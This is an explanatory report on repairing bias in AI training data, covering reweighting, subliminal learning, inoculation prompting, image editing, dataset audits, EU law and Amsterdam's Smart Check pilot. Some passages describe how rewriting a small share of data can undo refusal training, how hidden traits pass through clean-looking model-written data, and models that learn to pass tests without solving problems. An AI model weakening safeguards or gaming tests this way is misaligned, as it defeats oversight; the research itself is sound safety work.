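The choice of examples mattered more for strengthening refusals than for weakening them. Rewriting random examples to strengthen refusals had almost no effect, but on WildJailbreak, discouraging refusal in a random 2.5% of the data did nearly as much damage as discouraging it in the selected examples. A careless rewrite could therefore undo a lot of safety training.

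Luo and colleagues interpret the lower XSTest score as a sign that the repaired model refuses too many harmless requests. Over-refusal may explain part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because the score fell just as far when the rewritten answers discouraged refusal.

These findings are compatible with the two successes described above. Half of each dataset in the *Concept Influence* experiments was flawed in the same way, so removing the flawed examples removed most of what produced the trait. In an ordinary dataset, the remaining 97.5% may have much the same effect on the model as the 2.5% that a developer deletes. Patterning changed the weight of almost every pair and reversed thousands of them, which is closer to rewriting the data than to deleting it. If the delivery company found that its assessment-writing model was too harsh on career breaks, it would probably do better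 to rewrite the harsh assessments than to delete them.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Someone has to write the new answers, and the cheapest writer is often the model that the developer is trying to repair. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered a risk in this, which they called subliminal learning: a model can pass a trait to another model through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. The basic experiment has four steps:

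1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran this experiment with 10,000 number lists per dataset. Training a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with Qwen's default system prompt, and to as much as 97.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

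Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for why this happens when teacher and student share a starting model. In simplified form, suppose that fine-tuning changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

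Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's parameters in the direction the teacher's moved, and that direction includes the preference for cats. If the two began as different models, each has its own *J* and the overlap may be negative.

Later work shows that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers, and counted how often the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did.

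| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

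The last column covers only runs in which the trait clearly transferred, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. Larger models have shown no transfer in some tests. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student could gain skill at counting letters by training on ordinary answers from a teacher with the same base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

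However, number lists can convey very little, and replacement data is usually ordinary text. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Using a different model to write replacement data should reduce this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Filtering individual examples may not help either, because the signal can lie in the dataset as a whole. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, even though no single list was suspicious. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, it preserved only 5% to 36%, so other patterns must have carried most of the signal there.

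Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter, a small set of added parameters that developers often train in place of the whole model, and that it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues observed the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Differences in training settings may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

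A developer could easily miss the trait when testing the student. When Nief and colleagues kept Qwen's default system prompt in training but removed it for the test, the rate dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than they pick up the teacher's own trait.

The worst arrangement for a developer is to have a biased model write the replacement data and then train a copy of the same base model on it. Mentions of goblins spread in OpenAI's models partly through such a loop, although they were plainly visible in the text. Repeating the loop probably won't make the bias grow without limit. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits from teacher to student over several generations, and they mostly faded or held steady, though a repair has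 still failed if the bias holds steady.

Most of these experiments use strong, artificial preferences for animals, so they don't show how readily a weak bias against some job applicants would transfer to a student model. A developer can test for this by training a second student on replacement data from an unrelated model or from people, then measuring the original bias in both students.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the data

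When a developer can't replace flawed data, perhaps because every example has the flaw, they can use inoculation prompting, which keeps the answers unchanged and adds an instruction to produce the flaw. Suppose every assessment in the delivery company's fine-tuning data sounds too certain. The company would add "Write with more confidence than the evidence justifies" to each training prompt, then omit that sentence when recruiters use the model.

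Training changes a model only as far as its current outputs differ from the examples. Without an instruction to be overconfident, the model has to become overconfident in general to match the data. When the prompt includes that instruction, the model can already produce overconfident text by following it, so there is less pressure to change its default behaviour.

Two teams described the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment and the transfer of traits through subliminal learning. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in a paper with the same main title, tested four settings, including one with code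 that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skill.

The method only works if the developer knows about the flaw and can describe it. OpenAI could have written an instruction about goblins only after noticing them. The instruction also has to draw out the behaviour in the model before training. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt did this, the better it protected against the behaviour afterwards. Such a prompt may be difficult to write for subtle biases, since it isn't clear what sentence would make a model underrate women by exactly as much as a set of old hiring decisions does.

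The flaw also stays in the model, tied to the instruction. The model may become overconfident again when a user asks for confident assessments, or when a prompt merely resembles the training instruction. The wolf experiment showed that a learned trait can depend sharply on the prompt, so a developer should test an inoculated model both with and without the instruction.

### Whether these repairs generalise

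Repairs to fine-tuning data often work on the cases they were designed for but much less well on others. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several chat models on anti-stereotypical sentences from StereoSet, then tested them on questions in a different format, including the unanswerable questions from BBQ. Their score is the percentage of answers that don't follow the stereotype, so both "can't tell" and the anti-stereotypical choice count as good.

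The first experiment tested whether balancing the training data helps. The original 8,497 examples included 3,923 about race and only 319 about religion. The balanced version had about 2,100 for each of four types of bias, so each example about religion appeared almost seven times on average. Balanced data gave the better score in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence that balance matters, because chance alone would produce at least 10 wins 23% of the time and most of the differences were under 3 points. The paper also reports two different values for one of the scores, and using the other value would raise the count to 11 of 16.

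Plain fine-tuning on the balanced data barely changed the BBQ scores of some models and worsened others. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 50.3% to 40.3%. Its share of "can't tell" answers dropped from 24.5% to 1.7%. The share of anti-stereotypical answers rose from 25.7% to 38.6%, as intended, but the share of stereotyped answers also rose, from about 50% to 60%. Every training example made a definite claim about someone, so the model apparently learned to do the same. A better dataset would have included questions whose correct answer is that nobody can know.

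Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, usually did better than plain fine-tuning. It also generalised more widely. Training on gender pairs alone worked about as well across nine types of bias as training on all four types of pairs, and the researchers suspect that the gender examples were of higher quality. However, changing only the prompt generally worked better than any kind of retraining. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step while avoiding bias raised its BBQ score from 52.4% to 82.8%, while preference training raised it to 58.6%.

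*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic, which was trying to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score, but the models did no better in separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut misbehaviour on the test to almost nothing. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

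This may mean that examples close to the test teach a model how to respond to that kind of prompt, while more varied examples and explanations teach something that applies more widely. If so, the delivery company should be wary of retraining its model only on résumé pairs with the names swapped. The model may learn to treat both résumés in a pair equally and still write less favorable assessments of women in its normal work. To detect this, the company would need to hold back some realistic applications, in a format the training data never used, for a final test.

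## Projects that build replacement datasets

The repairs described so far use examples that the developer already has, or variations of them, but sometimes those examples lack what the repair needs. Suppose every good driver in the delivery company's file came from one agency and used its résumé template, and nobody else did. Reweighting can't teach a model to tell good driving from the template, because the file has no good drivers without the template and no other drivers with it. Reweighting can't correct wrong labels either. And if the company never recorded ethnicity, it can't calculate weights for ethnic groups or check whether a repair has helped them. In such cases, the company has to collect new records, relabel the old ones or generate the missing examples.

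### Collecting photographs with consent

Most public collections of photographs of people come from the web, and the people shown never agreed to be included or supplied the information used to label them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative, FHIBE, which Sony AI built from scratch. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania. The people shown reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and annotators marked the outlines of faces, bodies and clothing.

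Sony AI designed its consent forms to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. People in the photographs can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and the team then looks for a similar image to replace theirs. The companies that recruited participants had to pay them at least the local minimum wage for the estimated working time. The median payment to the people photographed was 12 times that minimum.

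Sony AI spent nearly $308,500 on 28,703 photographs, and about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. It kept just over a third of the photographs and rejected 5,855 for faulty consent or copyright forms alone. Spending came to about $74 per published photograph, not counting the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project at various times over two to three years.

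Collection alone cost about $30 per published photograph for FHIBE. At that price, replacing CelebA's 162,770 training images would cost nearly $5 million. A dataset with simpler annotations should cost less, since FHIBE's are unusually detailed. GeoDE, a geographically diverse set of photographs for object recognition, cost $1.08 per image.

FHIBE can't itself replace a biased training set. Its terms allow its use only for measuring and reducing bias, and forbid training on it except to build bias-mitigation tools. The training restriction keeps models from memorising the data they will be tested on.

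The detailed labels sometimes help researchers find a better fix than collecting more photographs of the group for which a model is least accurate. Three face-verification models, which judge whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she/her". Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group, and suggest making the models robust to changes in hairstyle. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly.

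The labels also helped explain contradictory test results. Person-detection models were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE but for lighter-skinned people on FACET, an older image set. For one of the models, the researchers looked only at FHIBE photographs showing most of the body and found no significant difference in accuracy between skin tones. A developer who had considered only skin tone might have collected the wrong photographs. But FHIBE is too small to settle many such questions, because half of its 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone have nine images or fewer.

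Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay attracted fraud. The recruiting companies offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, so someone could profit by submitting a stranger's picture. The team removed 3,848 suspicious photographs. These were more likely to show people who were older, had lighter skin, or had ancestry from Europe, the Americas or Oceania, so removing them changed the balance of the dataset, as filters for toxic text can. Staff then checked 400 of the remaining people at random, found 14 whose pictures were online, and excluded them too. A few dozen similar cases probably remain among the people they didn't check.

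### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM had tried a much faster method, which was to take existing pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In January 2019 it released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million of these photographs meant to make face recognition less biased. IBM added measurements of each face and estimates of age and gender. The photographers had published the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, but IBM didn't ask the people shown. That March, NBC News reported that people had no idea IBM was using their pictures.

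Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting scans of face geometry, and residents sued IBM under this law in 2020. A federal judge let most of the case proceed that September. Residents also sued Amazon and Microsoft, which had downloaded the dataset. In 2022, a court in Washington State ruled for both companies because too little of their conduct took place in Illinois.

According to Xiang and colleagues, many developers wrongly assume that a Creative Commons licence also covers privacy. Seven of the 27 earlier image datasets they compared with FHIBE were withdrawn by their creators. A developer who relied on one of these to correct a model's bias may have to repeat the correction with other data.

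### Relabelling

If the examples are sound and only the labels are wrong, the delivery company can pay people to judge the old applications again. (The health-care program described earlier needed a different target, as discussed below.) But the new labels can repeat the old bias if the guidelines contain it. Suppose the guidelines tell three raters to treat a career break as a sign of unreliability, and 30 of 100 suitable women have taken one. All three raters reject the same 30 women, so a majority vote doesn't correct the mistakes. If each rater had instead independently rejected 30 women at random, a majority vote would have rejected only about 22.

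High agreement means that the raters share a standard, which may still be unfair. Instructions can also change their ratings. In a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues, annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when the researchers had told them its probable dialect.

Xiang and colleagues measured how much labels depend on who supplies them. Different annotators at each vendor labelled the same 70 photographs three times. For outlines and body positions, agreement was above 90% both within and between vendors. For categories such as hairstyle, pose and scene, it was above 80% within a vendor but only 70% between vendors. Perhaps each vendor trains its staff to distinguish the categories differently, in which case choosing a vendor also means choosing a labelling standard. People probably disagree more about whether a job applicant is promising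 than about visible features like these.

The choice of annotators matters even when they disagree. Suppose a quarter of annotators recognise an insult that the others miss, and three randomly chosen annotators vote on each comment. Those who recognise the insult will be the majority on only 16% of panels, so the vote will usually label it harmless.

FHIBE includes each annotator's answer separately, along with any demographic details the annotator chose to share. A developer can then see whether labels differ between groups of annotators before deciding how to combine them. The people shown in the dataset reported their own personal characteristics. Quality checkers could add a second opinion on visible characteristics, such as eye colour, but could not overwrite the original answer.

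### Editing images to fill the gaps

A developer who can't find enough examples of a missing combination can try to generate them. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, do this by editing the photographs they already have. Nobody needs to tell their program what the shortcut is. It works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model, which describes images in words, lists keywords for each training image, such as "woman", "hair" and "dress".
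2. For each class, the program picks the keyword that looks most like a shortcut.
3. An image editor that follows written instructions changes this attribute and leaves the rest alone. For example, it turns a young woman into a young man.
4. The editor also changes the class while keeping the attribute. It turns the young woman into an old woman, and the program labels the result "old".
5. An ordinary classifier trains on the original images and both kinds of edits.

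In the second step, a keyword qualifies if the class is more common among images with that keyword than in the dataset as a whole. Among the qualifying keywords, the program picks the one with the highest mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class:

MI = H(class) − H(class | keyword)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a dataset has 100 young and 100 old people, so H(class) is 1 bit. If "woman" applies to 90 of the young people and 10 of the old, its mutual information is 0.53 bits. If "snow" applies to just one picture of a young person, it qualifies, but its mutual information is only 0.005 bits. The first condition is needed because "man" is as informative about who is young as "woman" is. When Seo and colleagues dropped that condition, the program picked "man" for both classes.

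They tested the method on four training sets without a single counterexample to the shortcut, and on a noisier collection of web photographs. The table gives accuracy on test images before and after the repair:

| Task | Shortcut | Counterexamples | Matching images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 0.6% → 91.3% | 100.0% → 96.6% |
| Young or old faces | Gender | 38.0% → 62.5% | 99.3% → 98.9% |
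| Dogs or cats | Fur colour | 20.0% → 59.0% | 97.3% → 96.9% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.7% → 58.3% | 95.1% → 91.5% |
| Doctors or nurses (web photographs) | Gender | 44.0% → 53.1% | 92.4% → 88.3% |

Editing helped in cases where reweighting could not have, but on every dataset except the digits, the classifier was still far less accurate on counterexamples than on matching images. The Waterbirds scores are lower than those reported earlier partly because these networks were trained from scratch on fully biased data. On the web photographs, which are closest to a real application, the average of the two accuracies rose by only 2.5 points.

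The gains did not come mainly from the extra images. Training on a random sample of the new dataset, no larger than the original, kept average accuracy within 1.3 points of the full-dataset result on three of the four fully biased sets and within 5 points on the fourth.

### Whether the editor adds its own bias

If every young person in a dataset is a woman and every old person is a man, the images alone don't show whether the classes refer to age or gender. That information comes from the class names and from what the editor learned in its own training, which may include stereotypes. When the editor makes a woman look old, it might also give her plainer clothes, and the classifier could then learn plain clothes as a sign of age. The experiments on subliminal learning showed a similar risk with model-written text.

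Editing seems safer than generating whole images. Seo and colleagues also had a model generate new pictures from written descriptions of the originals. Adding these to the training data lowered average accuracy on the young and old faces from 68.6% to 62.0%, while adding edited images instead raised it to 80.7%. The generated pictures often differed from the originals in pose or camera angle. In a separate check, 22 people gave 80 edited web photographs an average of 4.3 out of 5 for preserving everything that was not supposed to change. But someone viewing pictures one at a time would be unlikely to notice a slight tendency across thousands of them.

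Seo and colleagues warn that training only on edited images could introduce new biases, so they keep the originals in the dataset. But mixing the two creates another possible shortcut. In the set of faces, every man in an original photograph is old and every man in an edited one is young, while the reverse is true for women. A network able to detect faint traces of editing could combine them with gender to classify every training image correctly without learning anything about age. On new, unedited photographs, it would label every man old and every woman young.

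The results don't show whether this happened, but it could explain part of the remaining gap. A developer could reduce the risk by also running matching images through the editor with an instruction to change something irrelevant, so that traces of editing appear in every combination of age and gender.

### Checking a dataset before training

A developer can avoid some of these repairs by looking for shortcuts before training. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin cancer images from two clinics, one of which mainly treated high-risk patients. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly put a ruler in the picture to track how a skin mark was growing. A model could therefore learn to associate a camera or a ruler with cancer, then fail on phone photographs.

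Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built to find such problems. It gives each recorded attribute of the data two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, or how much the attribute alone reveals about the diagnosis. Detectability is how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high, because a model could recognise it and use it to predict the diagnosis.

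These are some of the scores for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions that the researchers sorted into malignant and benign. The scores are adjusted so that zero means no information beyond chance.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
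| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Original image height scored high even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. Height can be a proxy for the camera or clinic, which evidently affected the images in other ways too.

The researchers estimated how much damage a utility as low as 0.05 could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, made it about as informative as the riskiest real attributes, and trained a model. When they tested the model on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis, its AUC (the chance that it scores a random malignant image above a random benign one) fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, since the mark was always easy to detect and always misleading in the test.

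The scores can't distinguish a shortcut from a medically relevant sign, because both predict the diagnosis and both may be visible, so an expert has to decide. The tool checks only recorded attributes, so it would not list rulers unless someone had recorded them. Even if skin colour has a utility of zero, a model could still make more mistakes on dark skin if the dataset has few images of it.

The tool can also miss a link between an attribute and a group. In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, clinical specialty was more strongly associated with the label than race or sex was in two of three tasks. But one specialty had only female patients and another had about 95% Black patients, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat these groups differently.

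For text, the Vector Institute (2026), a Canadian AI research organisation, released a free tool called UnBias-Plus on 30 June 2026. It uses fine-tuned language models to mark biased passages in articles or training data, explain the problem and suggest replacements. False alarms are a serious weakness. In the institute's own comparison, several versions labelled unbiased articles as biased more than half the time, although others did much better. If 9,000 of a company's 10,000 documents were unbiased, such a version would wrongly flag more than 4,500. Automatically accepting its rewrites could change far more good text than bad, so it makes sense to test the chosen version on documents that people have already judged.

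### The law on sensitive data

To find a bias against a group, a developer usually needs to know who belongs to it, and privacy law often restricts that information. The GDPR generally forbids processing data about people's ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. These special categories don't include sex or age, so the delivery company could test for gender bias under the ordinary rules, but testing for ethnic bias legally is much harder.

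Article 10 of the EU's AI Act addresses this conflict. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the original exception in Article 10(5) allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this.

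The EU widened the exception with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A new Article 4a now also covers other AI systems and models, and the companies that use them. As DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and high-risk providers must meet all of these conditions:

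- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse and protects the data with strong security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- The provider controls and documents access, and no other party receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

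The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026, the National Law Review reported. To repair its model under these limits, the delivery company would first have to consider whether invented applications with different names could reveal the bias. It could not simply send applicants' ethnicity to an outside relabelling firm. Once it had corrected the bias and deleted the data, it might have to collect the data again to test the next version.

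Article 4a permits bias correction but creates no general duty to do it. The amendments also delayed the Article 10 duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. As of late 2026, a company can use the Article 4a exception but doesn't yet have to meet the Article 10 duties.

Orrick adds that hiring tools on the market before December 2027 will face the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. If full retraining on a repaired dataset counts as a substantial modification, a company that repairs an old model would take on duties it could avoid by leaving the bias in place. Discrimination law would still apply in either case.

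## Deployed systems tested before and after a repair

A repair can pass every test on stored data and still fail when the system is used on new people. Outsiders can check this only if an organisation measures a biased system, repairs it, measures it again in use and publishes the figures, which seldom happens. The city of Amsterdam came close to doing all of this with Smart Check, a model it built to decide which welfare applications to investigate.

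### Smart Check's first version

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and can pass them to investigators, who may ask for bank records, call the applicant in for a meeting or visit the applicant's home. An investigation may also delay payments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city adviser's figures that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial check. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

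The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that included the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and whether the applicant had received benefits before. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects a person's score. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

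The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Despite the designers' precautions, the model was biased against people without Dutch nationality. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
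| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Only the false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the last measure in the table to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

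These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch people and 47% of the Dutch people in the data deserved an investigation. Because those base rates differ, the conflict theorem described earlier means that no realistic repair could have equalised all the measures.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to Smart Check, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

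### The reweighting and the pilot

To repair the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Among people whose applications deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among people whose applications did not deserve investigation. The reweighing formula produces the same pattern when one group has a higher base rate.

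The repair worked by the city's chosen measure, since the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The first version had already flagged too many full-time parents, and the repair widened the gap between them and people without children. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

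In 2023 the city tried the repaired model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking out faulty applications. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November.

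The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The first figure is rough because several existing teams did the work in house. If the model had performed as planned, the projected savings would have covered both sums in less than three months. The city did not split the total between building the model and repairing it, so the total can't be compared directly with the cost of a retraining run.

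### Why the bias came back reversed

The reweighting does not obviously explain the reversal. Before the pilot, the city had tested the reweighted model and found almost no gap by nationality and a gap against men. If the pilot used the same model, something else must have changed, such as the applicants, the threshold or the standard staff used to judge flagged cases. Chance could also have played a part.

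The gap between the training data and ordinary applications probably explains why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases were positive, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases were positive, that 7% of applications really deserve an investigation, and that the data differ in no other way. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. To convert these to real odds, multiply them by 0.07/0.93:

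1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a chance of about 9%

Applicants just above the threshold would then be about ten times as likely to be innocent as not. The true share may be higher or lower than 7%, because caseworkers miss some faulty applications and flag some sound ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the low threshold by raising it, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

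The training data also left out everyone whom caseworkers had decided not to investigate. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, with equally many faulty applications in each group. Caseworkers send investigators 40 faulty applications from each group, along with 60 sound applications from Dutch people and 40 from non-Dutch people. In the training data, 40% of the Dutch cases and 50% of the non-Dutch cases are then faulty, so a model would wrongly learn that non-Dutch applicants are riskier. This could explain the first version's bias, and it fits what the city found about its caseworkers. If so, reweighting towards equal base rates was a sensible repair, but the reversal remains unexplained.

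Subjective labels might account for some of it. The city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" in different ways. If the people who judged the pilot's cases were stricter or more lenient than earlier investigators, the count of wrongful flags would change even with the same model and applicants. The caseworkers' own bias makes it more plausible that such differences would affect some groups more than others.

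The city corrected only for nationality and didn't try to correct the bias against men. The weights could have affected men and women indirectly if the sexes were unevenly spread across nationalities. But the model was still biased against men after the city applied the weights, so the weights alone can't explain its bias against women a few months later.

The pilot was also small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 146 wrongly flagged, or 26 more. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. Chance could therefore explain much of the difference between men and women, though it less convincingly explains reversals in most of the groups tested.

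Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse Reports, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned only totals for each group. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain. The newsroom found no sign of tampering and considers the overall results the same. Still, group totals aren't enough to determine whether a few unusual types of application produced most of the reversal.

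### Who checked the applications

Accounts differ on what the caseworkers did during the pilot, even though the two journalistic ones come from the same joint investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a Dutch register of government algorithms, enforcement staff checked the applications the model flagged, and other staff could still refer ones it had passed.

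These accounts would be compatible if people reviewed the applications but nobody screened them without knowing the model's result. A fair comparison between the model and caseworkers needs independent judgments of the same applicants. Without these, the city could tell that the model was biased during the pilot, but not whether caseworkers would have been more or less biased with the same 1,600 applications. The sources also disagree on the pilot's dates, which are April to July 2023 in the register and June to August in Lighthouse Reports' account.

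The register entry marks Smart Check as out of use, but its list of advantages still includes the favourable test results of more equal treatment for most groups and better accuracy than staff. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the pilot for failing on both points.

### Whether the city should have continued

Some critics objected to the project regardless of the model's error rates. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and some other features from the model. But in March 2022, before the first bias results, the council asked the city to abandon the experiment as a threat to citizens' fundamental rights. It considered the model disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

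Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that past behaviour is not a legitimate basis for judging what citizens will do. He also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave a hidden bias against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes. He suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

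Staff thought the city had given up too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. A longer trial could have resolved some open questions, especially if the city had raised the threshold and had caseworkers screen the same applications independently. But it would also have put more people at risk of needless investigations while the city looked for the fault, and no result would have answered the Council's objection.

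When the pilot ended, the city went back to its caseworkers despite their own bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this decision also had consequences for fairness. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

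### A better target in American health care

The American health-care program described earlier predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs, which reweighting was poorly suited to fix. It predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients, so an audit comparing its predictions with actual spending would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

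In their 2019 paper, Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. To test whether the choice of target caused the bias, they trained three new models on the same features and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the top 3% of scores, the level at which the program enrolled patients automatically:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% |
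|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The third model put almost twice as many Black patients in the top group as the first. The patients and features were the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the target much better than Amsterdam's before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of its weights.

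The researchers contacted the program's developer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

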